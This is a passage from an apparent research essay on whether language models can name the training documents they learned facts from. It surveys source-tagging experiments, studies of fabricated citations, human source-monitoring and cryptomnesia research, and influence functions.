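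Llama-3-8B named the right dataset 95.89 per cent of the time, on average across the datasets. Mo and colleagues also trained a separate one-billion-parameter classifier to name the dataset from an answer's text alone, and it scored 97.95 per cent. Even a simple measure of how much an answer's wording overlaps with the answers in each dataset scored 94.40 per cent.

This near-equality shows that a high tracing score doesn't require any memory of training. The classifier had no access to the larger model's parameters and did not see the question. Medical advice, descriptions of made-up novelists and single-letter answers about pathogens are easy to tell apart, and telling them apart is enough to name the dataset. The larger model could still be using a memory of training, but the score can't show whether it is.

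The way Mo and colleagues scored the tags adds to the problem. They tested the models on questions kept out of training, and counted a tag as right if it named the dataset the question came from, even if the model had not learned the answer from that dataset. On WMDP, the Qwen-3-8B model answered 77.10 per cent of the questions correctly before this training and 78.19 per cent afterwards. If both figures are for the same questions, the model was right both times on at least 55 of every 100. It gave the WMDP tag for all of them. So for most of its correct answers, the model was credited for naming a dataset it had not needed.

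Mo and colleagues have three replies to the suspicion that their models only recognise the look of a dataset. In one of them, they turned questions from ChatDoctor and TruthfulQA into two-way multiple-choice questions and told the models to answer with a single letter. The outside methods did much worse, falling almost to zero on TruthfulQA, because they had only the letter to analyse. The trained models still gave the right tags, but they had the question as input as well as the letter. The comparison would need a classifier that also reads the question. Without one, the result shows only that the models did not depend on the wording of the answer.

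Their second reply concerns the wording of the questions. They had a language model break the biographies of TOFU's invented authors into separate facts and write new questions from them, some combining several facts. Both models tagged these questions correctly every time. This is good evidence against the idea that the models had memorized sentence patterns. But TOFU is the only one of the five datasets about these authors. A new question about the invented Chilean crime writer Jaime Vasquez still names him, and his name is enough to identify the dataset. The Qwen model did better on the new questions than on the ordinary TOFU test, where it scored 91.69 per cent, so the rewording hardly made the task harder.

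The third reply comes from a test that required two sources at once. Using a collection called QuoteSum, Mo and colleagues took pairs of text fragments, gave each fragment its own tag, and wrote separate questions and answers about each. They then asked questions that required knowledge from both fragments, generated ten responses to each question, and counted a success if both correct tags appeared among the ten. The Llama model succeeded 99.60 per cent of the time, and the classifier 95.77 per cent. When they made generation almost deterministic, the Llama model's score fell to 82.06 per cent, because it often produced only one of the two tags.

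The model had never seen a question with two tags, so it must have generalised from what it learned about each fragment. Yet it answered only 30.06 per cent of the questions correctly, so for most questions it gave both sources but not the answer that followed from them. It may have done little more than recognise the topic, like a person who can name the two books that would settle a question but can't answer it. The scoring was also lenient, since a wrong tag among the ten responses did not count against the model, although Mo and colleagues report that unrelated tags received almost no probability.

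A more direct test would be to leave out one dataset, train again and see which answers change. Mo and colleagues did not run this test, though their appendices cover other matters such as general ability, speed and whether the trigger alters the answers. They describe the tags as indicating the dataset responsible for a behaviour, but they measured how well the tags match the dataset a question came from.

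### Swapping the source

A thought experiment can separate how a model learns a fact from how it learns to attach a source to that fact, which these studies do not do. Suppose a developer trains a model on the town history of Tarvik, the only training document that says the town's lighthouse was first lit in 1887. Later, the developer trains the same model on a card index. One card names an encyclopedia entry as the source for the first lighting but does not give the year, and the entry itself is not in the training data. A user then asks the model when the lighthouse was first lit and where it learned this.

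The model will probably answer 1887 and cite the encyclopedia. Suppose that before training on the card index, the model gave the encyclopedia's title a probability of 0.01 after the answer "1887", and gave the town history's title 0.30. If we treat each title as a single token, the loss on the encyclopedia's title is about 4.6. Training on the card lowers that loss to about 0.1 once the probability reaches 0.90. The probability of "1887" need not change. (The developer may have to write the card as a question and answer, because the models of Huang and colleagues did poorly at learning to cite from titles alone.) Training raises the probability of whatever title the text supplies, and the loss calculation does not take into account which document taught the model the date.

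Removing documents would show that the date and the citation came from different sources. Without the town history, the model could not give the date, though it might still connect the lighthouse with the encyclopedia. Without the card index, it would give the date but not cite the encyclopedia. The encyclopedia entry and the keeper's logbook have no removal effect. Even so, the model produced both the date and the citation from its own parameters, and the citation names a real work. If the entry gives 1887, a reader who looks it up will find that it supports the answer. The first two premises of the argument are true here, and the third may be true if the model retains some link to the town history. The fourth is false, because a different link determined the citation.

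Khalifa and colleagues came across a version of this by accident. To save computing time, developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence. In their first runs, when the model predicted a document's code, it could use the text of neighbouring documents, and it learned to associate the code with their facts. Khalifa and colleagues report, without giving figures, that this severely damaged citation, and they prevented it in all later experiments.

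The argument could still be defended if the model has some record of having read the town history that better training could bring out. Models do seem to keep a similar record within a single conversation. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an answer had come from a document in the prompt or from their own knowledge. When they replaced the internal state left over from answering with the state from another run, in which the model had read a different document, the model's report changed to match the other run every time. But that state lasts only as long as the conversation. It may help a model report that it answered from memory, but reporting which of its training documents the answer came from would require much more.

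The best evidence for a lasting record comes from Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced the names with made-up ones and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on one group after another. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could tell people in the first group from people in the last with more than 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. In a version with two groups, they trained the model to report which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8 per cent of the names left out of this training. Differences in the model's confidence did not fully explain the result. Parameters can therefore hold some information about when a model learned something, and a model can learn to report it.

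That supports the third premise, but the record is a poor guide to documents. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, the record for that group moved to the most recent position. If this happened in Tarvik, the card index, which mentions the lighthouse again, could overwrite the trace of when the model read the town history. The record is also weak for individual pieces of text. When both stages covered the same people but contained different questions about them, a classifier could tell which stage a particular question came from only about 60 per cent of the time. After the model was trained further on all the data mixed together, the classifier could no longer do even that. Developers ordinarily shuffle pretraining data, so a record of single documents would have to survive similar mixing.

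A model trained in the usual way is therefore most likely to cite whatever appeared next to the fact, or next to its subject, in the training text. Khalifa and colleagues put each code inside the only document that contained the fact, so a correct code in their corpus necessarily also identified the document the model learned the fact from. In ordinary web text, titles appear in reviews, reading lists, library catalogues and footnotes, in which writers record where they themselves read something.

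## What fabricated references show about how citations are made

A model can also cite a work that does not exist. The model cannot have learned anything from that work, so something else must explain the *fabricated reference*, and the same explanation might apply to citations of real works.

### How a model composes a reference

Suppose a model has answered that the Tarvik lighthouse was first lit in 1887, and the user asks for a scholarly reference. References have a rigid format, so the model assigns a high probability to a surname coming first. The most likely surnames belong to people who write about lighthouses or coastal history, and the program picks Halvorsen. The model then predicts a title that fits the question, which may be "Lighthouses of the Tarvik Coast". A journal of maritime history fits that title, 1994 fits the journal, and volume 12 fits the year. Each part is likely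 given the parts before it, but the program never checks whether Halvorsen wrote such an article.

The probability of the whole reference, given the question and the answer, is a product:

P(author) × P(title | author) × P(journal | author, title) × P(year | author, title, journal)

Suppose a real reference has ten points where the model could plausibly go wrong, and the model gives the correct continuation a probability of 0.9 at each. The chance of reproducing the whole reference is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. At 0.99 it is about 90 per cent, and at 0.5 about one in a thousand. An early mistake also affects the rest, because the model predicts the later parts to fit the wrong beginning.

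The parts of a fabricated reference are often real. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM, a method of customer analysis. The model cited "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal and page numbers. No such paper exists, but Niimi found some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal in different real publications.

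A correct answer can come with an invented reference because the model predicts the two separately. Many documents may give the date of the lighthouse, and the model can use any wording that ends in 1887, but a reference has to match one work. Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 160 questions about growing crops and requested evidence with each answer. An agricultural scientist judged 13.1 per cent of the answers fully correct and 37.5 per cent partly correct. Of the 450 references, 385 (86 per cent) did not exist, so many of the correct answers almost certainly came with invented ones. The invented references mostly named real journals, with volume and issue numbers that matched the years. They often named real researchers, although some were prominent in medicine.

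The opposite also happened when ChatGPT was asked about phosphorus and soil carbon. It cited a real article that contained very good evidence, but its answer didn't use that evidence and was wrong.

### Rates without web search

Early studies found high rates of fabricated references. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) examined short papers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote in April 2023 on 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge. Walters and Wilder searched for all 636 works cited and found that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were fabricated. Only 2 per cent of the fabricated references to articles named a journal that did not exist.

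In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) gave three chatbots the selection criteria of 11 medical reviews about shoulder injuries and asked for studies that met them. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. Across 362 references, the hallucination rates were 39.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 28.6 per cent for GPT-4 and 91.4 per cent for Google's Bard.

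Measurements from 2026 cover newer models, but their definitions of failure vary. The table gives results for models that cited without web search.

| Study | Models | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Three databases contain no sufficiently similar work | 9.3 to 23.8% |
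| Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard* | GPT-5.2-thinking | The work does not exist or its details are wrong | 28.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 38.6% |
| *NitiBench+* (2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | The cited Thai law or section does not exist | 0 of 6,157 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | The same | 1 of 4,940 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | The same | 1 of 3,692 |

Naser's headline fabrication rates are higher, at 11.4 to 56.8 per cent, because he required a closer match. But he then used a model with web search to check 75 references that had narrowly missed that standard, and found that 71 were real. The lower figures in the table, which count such references as real, are therefore probably more accurate.

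The near-zero rates in *NitiBench+* come from the newest models, so progress may explain part of the difference. The subject also matters, because a country has a limited number of laws and numbers their sections in order. Even a guessed section number will often exist, while a guessed article title almost never will.

Models invent more references on subjects that fewer people write about. In Naser's test, under the stricter standard, models invented 26.6 per cent of references on artificial intelligence and language processing, and 50.1 per cent on structural engineering. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* compared GPT-4o's references on three psychiatric disorders. According to Naser, GPT-4o invented 6 per cent of the references on major depression and 28 to 29 per cent of those on less familiar disorders.

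### Rates with web search

Fan and colleagues also ran their two models with web search on the same kind of research questions. The failure rate fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Search did less to ensure that the cited work supported the claim. GPT-5.2-thinking failed that test for 73.8 per cent of claims without search and 51.6 per cent with it.

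*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1 per cent) from the default version of ChatGPT-5 were fabricated. That is close to the rates with search, but it is unclear how often ChatGPT-5 searched the web, so the figure can't be grouped with the rates either with or without search.

### Invented references in published papers

Audits of published papers measure how many invented references remain after the authors, and sometimes reviewers, have had a chance to remove them. These audits can't show whether a model gave a reference from memory or after a search.

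*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit, which covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. The researchers searched for each title in large databases and measured how far the share of missing titles had risen above its level before chatbots were widely used. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of references in three of the collections, and 1.9 per cent in SSRN, a repository for social science and law. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. This estimate is based on the overall rise in missing titles, so it doesn't identify which references are invented.

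Smaller audits checked individual references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, found in 53 of 4,841 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Such counts depend on reliable detection. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate of invented references in 50 surveys of AI research at 17 per cent. Extracting the references again from the papers' source files lowered the rate to about 0.14 per cent.

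Invented references can also become training data. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers cite but that do not seem to exist. A later model trained on those papers could learn such a reference and repeat it exactly. The reference would then come from its training data, even though nobody wrote the work.

### Asking the model who wrote it

If a model invents a title, it should have no stored information about who wrote the work. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used this idea to detect fabrication without consulting a database. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if a web search for the quoted title returned any result. Four experts checked a sample of 100 titles,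 and each agreed with the search on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8 per cent of its titles, and the other models invented a larger share.

They then asked the same model about each title in two ways:

- The direct method asked whether the work existed. They tried three wordings, asked each ten times, and scored the title by the share of answers that were "yes".
- The indirect method asked who had written the work, three times in separate sessions. The model then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100 per cent, and the average was the title's score.

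The indirect method is like questioning witnesses separately and comparing their accounts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.878 at telling GPT-4's real titles from its invented ones. The best direct question scored 0.887, and combining the methods did better than either alone. The indirect method did better than the direct one for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither worked well for the smaller Llama models.

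Agrawal and colleagues list 30 real and 30 invented titles from GPT-4 with their indirect scores. Twenty-six of the invented titles scored zero, meaning the author lists GPT-4 gave for each title had nothing in common, while 19 of the real titles scored a perfect 1. GPT-4 therefore had information about many of the real works that it lacked for most of the invented ones, but it produced both kinds of title when asked for existing references. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that fabrication is at least partly a problem of how models generate text, not only of what they learn in training.

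The test made errors in both directions. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors all three times. Those two people wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the invented title was close enough to bring up their names. Two of the 30 real titles scored zero, so a model can evidently produce a real title without being able to name its authors.

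Naser found a similar pattern by repeating requests for references. References that a model gave in at least two of three attempts were confirmed in the databases 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.6 per cent for those it gave only once. Consistency is therefore a useful sign that a work exists.

Asking a model to name a work's authors gives only weak evidence about where it learned a fact. A model that names the Tarvik town history's author correctly every time may know the book only from a library catalogue. Another model might learn the lighthouse's date from a copy of the book without its title page, and then fail to name the author. The test checks whether the model has stored a link between a title and its authors, but a document is a causal source only if its text helped produce the answer.

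### From invented references to real ones

Language models produce both real and invented references by predicting likely tokens. That process can reproduce a reference the model has stored or invent one when it has stored nothing, so fabricated references don't show that all citations are unrelated to where a model learned something.

Prediction alone can explain why ChatGPT reproduces some references exactly. If a model has trained on the same reference thousands of times, it may give each correct token a probability close to 1, and the program will then reproduce the reference without any special treatment. Walters and Wilder suggest instead that the software may try to recognise references and copy them exactly, because one might expect all of ChatGPT's references to be wrong if it relied on prediction alone.

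Niimi's results fit this explanation. He asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. Among references to real papers, accuracy rose with the paper's citation count. Above about 1,200 citations, GPT-4.1 often reproduced the details almost perfectly, including the 12 authors of one well-known paper in the right order. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journals and co-authors. Whether it got the year right had no clear relation to the citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model usually guesses the year from when the topic was popular.

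A model may therefore recall part of a reference and make up the rest. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found further signs of this in 108,000 references from nine open models. Titles were correct 11 to 57 per cent of the time and authors only 3 to 20 per cent, depending on the model and the number of references requested. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect errors in each part of a reference from one model's internal activity. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the classifiers scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the part they were trained on but close to 0.5 on the others, so signs of a wrong title did not help to detect wrong authors.

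Real references can therefore come from memory in a way that invented ones do not. Niimi measured citation count, the number of other works that cite a paper, and each of those works prints the paper's reference in its own list. A model can learn the reference from those lists without training on the paper, so even a perfectly recalled reference may not come from the paper itself. Famous papers are also copied and discussed more, so Niimi's result doesn't show that the lists alone are responsible.

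Fabrication refutes the stronger claim that a model cites a work only when training has linked the work to the fact. It also means that if 20 per cent of a model's citations are fabricated, at most 80 per cent can name a causal source. The figure could be zero if the model learned all its facts from documents other than the ones it cites, so a fall in fabrication is not evidence that the remaining citations name causal sources. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the sections of Thai law that it cited, but it could have learned their contents from textbooks or court judgments.

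### Restricting a model to real titles

Khalifa et al. and Huang et al. kept their models from inventing sources by letting them name only documents on a list. But the list gives a model no information about which document taught it a fact. The model that Huang et al. tested on scientific papers still almost never cited the right paper until they trained it to connect facts with titles.

Suppose a model learned the date of the Tarvik lighthouse from an encyclopedia entry alone, and knows the town history only from a library catalogue. Treat each title as a single token. After the answer "1887", the model gives these probabilities:

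| Title | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| An invented title | 0.50 | 0 |
| The town history | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The encyclopedia entry | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Other real titles | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The restriction removes the invented title and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. If the program always picks the most likely title, it now cites the town history instead of an invented work. The town history is a real book, and it supports the answer if it gives the date, but it is still not the causal source. If the program picks at random according to the probabilities, it will cite the encyclopedia twice as often as before, but only because the invented title is gone. The town history is still three times as likely as the encyclopedia, and the share of real citations that name the causal source does not change.

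Titles are several tokens long, which creates another problem. A model might begin with "Lighthouses of the" on its way to the invented title "Lighthouses of the Tarvik Coast". If the only listed title with that beginning is "Lighthouses of the Baltic", the program has to produce that title instead. A reader who searched for the invented title would have found nothing and had a reason to doubt the citation. With the restriction, the reader finds a real book and has to read it to discover that it never mentions Tarvik.

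## Human errors about where a memory came from

People also name real but wrong sources for things they remember correctly. A historian who is asked where she learned that the Tarvik lighthouse was first lit in 1887 may sincerely name a book on her shelf, although she read the date in a newspaper. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for decades, and according to their main theory, people often infer a source instead of remembering it.

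### How people work out a source

*Source monitoring* is the process by which people judge where a memory came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argue that people base these judgements on the qualities of the remembered experience, using criteria that vary with the situation. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia article of the same name that a memory includes features, such as how something looked, where it happened and what the person was thinking, but usually no label that gives its source. People compare these features with what they expect from each possible source. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that she heard it on the radio.

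Such features are imperfect evidence. Memories of real events tend to be more vivid than memories of imagined ones, but some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People usually judge a memory's source quickly, and reason more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then recalls that Frank was out of town.

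General knowledge also affects where people think a memory came from. *Source memory for advertisements* describes how people may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, even if they have no memory of reading it. Their guess will usually be right if the newspaper prints what they expect, but wrong if it has printed something out of character.

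Johnson and Mitchell write that right and wrong judgements come from the same process. So someone who names the right source may not have remembered it.

### Remembering a fact but not its source

Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, studied *source amnesia*, in which a person remembers information but has no memory of the episode in which she learned it. One of two experimenters read participants made-up statements about people, some of whom were well known. The researchers later tested whether participants remembered each statement and who had read it. Because the statements were made up, participants could not have learned them anywhere else. Khalifa and colleagues used invented biographies for much the same reason.

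Children often remember a fact without its source. In *Trajectories of hippocampal subregion development in the first years of life*, school-aged children remembered on average 50 per cent of the new facts they were taught, but the source for only 21 per cent. When they were wrong about where they learned a fact, younger children were more likely than older ones to name a source outside the experiment.

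The human case that most resembles a language model is CJ, a man who has had amnesia since childhood. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* describes how researchers taught him the meanings of unfamiliar abbreviations and later asked where he had learned them. He tended to give plausible but wrong answers, which changed from one test to the next even for the same abbreviation. Five years after the training, he named the study's second author as his source for half of the new abbreviations, although that author had never attended the sessions. He sometimes correctly named the researcher who had taught him. The paper suggests that even then he probably did not remember the sessions, and had come to regard the researcher as a plausible source.

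### Taking someone else's idea for one's own

In *cryptomnesia*, or unconscious plagiarism, a person remembers someone else's idea but believes it is her own. Brown and Murphy ran the best-known experiment on this in 1989. According to an account quoted in The Marginalian (2014), groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall only his or her own examples, and finally to think of ones that nobody had given. When recalling their own examples, 75 per cent of the students plagiarised at least once, and 70 per cent did when thinking of new ones. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a much lower error rate of 3 to 9 per cent, but this seems to be a share of answers, not of students. If 7 per cent of answers are plagiarised, a student who gives 16 answers has about a 69 per cent chance of plagiarising at least once.

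Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, see two weaknesses in this method. The students had to recall as many examples as they had originally given, so they may have included answers they doubted to reach that number. The method also detects only one kind of mistake, because nobody asked the students to recall what the others had said.

Hollins and colleagues at Plymouth University had pairs of people name examples of categories such as fruit and sports. When participants later tried to list their partner's examples, a larger share of their answers came from the wrong person than when they listed their own. In a follow-up, participants sorted everything they recalled into two columns, one for their own ideas and one for their partner's. They put 6.3 per cent of their own ideas and 9.4 per cent of their partner's in the wrong column after one day, and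 17.2 and 22.1 per cent after a week. People lose track of who said what, which can look like theft, but the difference between the two error rates was not statistically significant, so these results don't suggest any special tendency to steal ideas.

Other experiments varied the clues available to people. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999), in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, found that these errors depend on how similar the sources are, whether the person is distracted, and the setting in which they recall the ideas. People took more ideas from a partner of the same sex, and more when they recalled the ideas alone than when the partner was present. Preston and Wegner, in *The Eureka Error*, had pairs take turns solving anagrams while squeezing a handgrip. People claimed their partner's answers more often if they had squeezed hard during the problem and relaxed as the solution appeared. They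 seem to have mistaken the effort of squeezing for the effort of solving. We would expect these findings if people infer a memory's source from clues.

A copyright case shows how others can identify a source that a person has forgotten. A New York court considered whether George Harrison had copied his song "My Sweet Lord" from "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. Harrison testified about how the song had developed, but could not recall how its main phrase took its final form. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd.* (1976), Judge Owen concluded that Harrison had infringed the copyright, though he had not copied deliberately. Owen thought Harrison chose the notes because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he did not consciously remember.

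Owen based this conclusion on two facts that did not depend on Harrison's memory. Harrison knew the earlier song, and the two songs shared a very unusual pattern. Each repeats one short phrase four times, then another three or four times, with an identical grace note in the same place. Both phrases were in the public domain, so Harrison could have heard either one anywhere. But his own expert witness had never come across that sequence in another song, which made a different source unlikely. This kind of argument would not work for a date like 1887, which appears in several documents.

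### Forgetting what the chatbot wrote

People can also lose track of what a machine contributed. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a "computer partner" at finding words in puzzles, and found substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues ran a similar test with a modern chatbot. They asked 184 people for five ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence about each idea. Participants produced half of the ideas and half of the sentences on their own, and took the rest from a chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea and the sentence had come from themselves or from work with the chatbot, and how sure they were.

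The table shows the results for the ideas, as estimated by a statistical model.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea's source | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 |

When participants had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they did worse than chance, yet their confidence hardly fell. In that group, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. They probably assumed that the idea was theirs if the sentence in front of them sounded like their own writing. Many participants said they had used writing style as a clue.

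Zindulka and colleagues also estimated how often people remembered a source and how often they guessed it. Among the ideas that participants recognised, they remembered the source 39 per cent of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and chose the chatbot in 43 per cent of those guesses. The chance of naming the right source is therefore:

- for a participant's own idea, 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57, or about 74 per cent
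- for a chatbot's idea, 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43, or about 65 per cent

These estimates are averages, and the statistical model behind them did not fit every aspect of the data. Even so, over 40 per cent of the correct answers seem to have been lucky guesses. A language model's correct citations could also include many guesses, though with thousands of titles to choose from, it would have to base those guesses on the topic.

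### Where models resemble people

Like people, models can learn a fact but be unable to identify its source, as happened when Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 about scientific papers. CJ's case is a better comparison than the historian's because CJ, like a model, learned facts through repeated training and, as far as the researchers could tell, did not remember the sessions. His correct answers about the researcher also resemble a separately learned association. He could name the right source because he had learned that it was plausible.

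Both people and models also seem to infer sources from plausibility. One model wrongly cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen" as its source for the end of Copenhagen's basketball season, much as a person might wrongly attribute a left-wing opinion to a left-wing newspaper. Such guesses are often right, since most facts about Copenhagen basketball probably appear in documents with "Copenhagen" in the title. A model can go further than most people would and invent a reference, including page numbers.

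The comparison between people and models is less clear for confidence. In the study by Zindulka and colleagues, people's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, and it was a poor guide when the idea and the sentence had different sources. A model's citation looks equally definite whether it is right or wrong. The model may still have some information about the citation's reliability, as GPT-4 did about which titles were real. That information doesn't necessarily extend to where the model learned a fact.

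Cryptomnesia is a poor match for a wrong self-citation. Harrison believed he had no source, while a model that cites the wrong book does name a source. A model that reproduces a passage from its training data as if it were new text would be closer to Harrison's case.

### What models lack

A healthy person can usually recall the episode in which they learned something. The historian may remember a reading room and a brittle page, and conclude that she was reading an old newspaper. She can also check the memory against others. If she bought the book on her shelf only after she had given a lecture about the lighthouse, she can't have learned the date from it. According to Johnson and Mitchell, source monitoring depends on binding the features of an event together, and the hippocampus, a part of the brain, is central to that process.

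Training on the newspaper piece slightly changes a model's parameters and, at most, links the date to whatever name appeared beside it. If the developer removed the newspaper's name before training, the model never had it, so it would be misleading to say that the model forgot its source. The closest thing to an episodic memory is the faint record of training stages that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found.

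People also know many things without remembering how they learned them. *Who Said What?* explains that psychologists distinguish this kind of knowing from remembering. Most adults know that Paris is the capital of France but couldn't say when they learned it. If someone insisted on a source, they might name a school atlas. A model's knowledge from training resembles this kind of knowing more than the historian's memory of an afternoon in the reading room. But an adult can also say that she doesn't remember, and most people would accept that answer.

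### Testing models on their own conversations

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models a test designed for people. *Reality monitoring* is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they only imagined. For some word pairs, the prompt supplied both words and the model had to copy the second; for others, the model had to make up the second word. The model then had to classify each second word as supplied by the prompt or made up by itself, and rate its confidence.

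In the first experiment, the question came straight after the pair. All six models correctly identified every word they had made up. When they failed on a supplied word, it was often because they had copied it wrongly.

In the second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before the questions began. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76.3 per cent of the supplied words but only 38.5 per cent of their own. Ranjan and colleagues relate this to the theory that perceived events leave richer features than imagined ones. A simpler explanation is that the models mostly answered "external", meaning that the word was supplied. A model that gives that answer three quarters of the time without being able to tell the two apart will be correct for about 75 per cent of supplied words and 25 per cent of its own. On a measure that corrects for a preference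 for one answer, most of the models could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was a clear exception.

In the second experiment, the models' confidence did not depend on whether each answer was right. When told after each answer whether it was correct, Llama 3.3 became more accurate on the shorter lists, but its confidence became misleading, tending to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. With the same feedback, the smallest Gemma model began to give systematically reversed answers. These are older models, and the strongest ones of late 2026 may do better.

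These experiments test a model's memory of the current conversation, not of its training. The model's parameters do not change during the test, and the words and its earlier replies are all in the text from which it predicts its next answer, so it can succeed by finding a word there and checking who supplied it. It has no such text to check for a fact learned in training. The test also offers only two options, the user or the model. If a model supplies "1887" from memory, the correct answer is "internal" whether it learned the date from the town history, the encyclopedia or the newspaper, so even a perfect score would not show which of the three it learned from.

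### Explanation or redescription

There is a strong case that the analogy only redescribes the error. Saying that a model has source amnesia just means that it gives a fact without the right source, which we already knew. The theory adds something for people because researchers can use a distraction or a handgrip to change the clues, then watch the errors change. It is not obvious what would count as a distraction for a model recalling its training. Johnson and colleagues also say that source monitoring usually requires "relatively differentiated phenomenal experience", which roughly means that different memories feel different to the person. Nothing in the citation experiments suggests that a model's choice of title depends on anything similar. The prediction of likely tokens already explains why it names a plausible book.

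Similar errors in people and language models can also have different causes. When people study lists of related words, they often falsely remember other related words that weren't on the list. In Ranjan and colleagues' first experiment, related word pairs instead made the models slightly better at copying what the prompt had supplied.

The analogy is more useful for designing tests. Research on people shows that they can identify a source correctly by remembering it or by guessing well, and that cases where the plausible source is wrong can separate the two. Suppose the only training document that dates the Tarvik lighthouse is a cookbook by the keeper's daughter. A model that guesses by topic will cite a history of the town, while a model that has linked the date to the document can cite the cookbook. Huang and colleagues came close to such a test when they grouped questions by how well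 the right title stood out, and guessing by topic could not fully explain their results.

Even then, the model might have learned the link from a library catalogue. Hollins and colleagues could tell which ideas their participants had misattributed because they had a record of who had said what, and because the first person to say a word was its only source in the experiment. To check a model the same way, a researcher needs to know which documents contained the date and which of them the model needed in order to learn it.

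## Influence estimates as a check on citations

Retraining a model without each of its documents in turn would show which ones it needed, but this is infeasible with millions of documents. An *influence estimate* takes less computation. It is a score, usually computed from the gradients of a single finished model, that approximates how a training document changed an answer. If a model cites the town history for the date of the Tarvik lighthouse, a researcher could score every training document for the answer "1887" and see whether the town history ranks near the top. The reliability of this check depends on how closely the scores match the effects of removing documents from training.

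### From one document to a changed answer

Most of these estimates derive from the *influence function*. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it comes from statistical work Hampel published in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. The method calculates where the parameters would settle if one document had slightly more or less weight in training.

Let θ stand for the parameters, n for the number of training documents and L(z) for the loss on a document z. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. At that minimum the average gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step could lower the loss further. Now give document z a little extra weight, ε. Its gradient, ∇L(z), upsets the balance, and the parameters must shift by some amount Δ to restore it:

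H Δ + ε ∇L(z) = 0

H is the *Hessian*, a table that records how the average gradient changes as each parameter moves, so H Δ is the change in the gradient that the shift produces. Solving for the shift gives:

Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts a training example's gradient into a change in the parameters. The parameters have to move further to bring the total gradient back to zero where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply.

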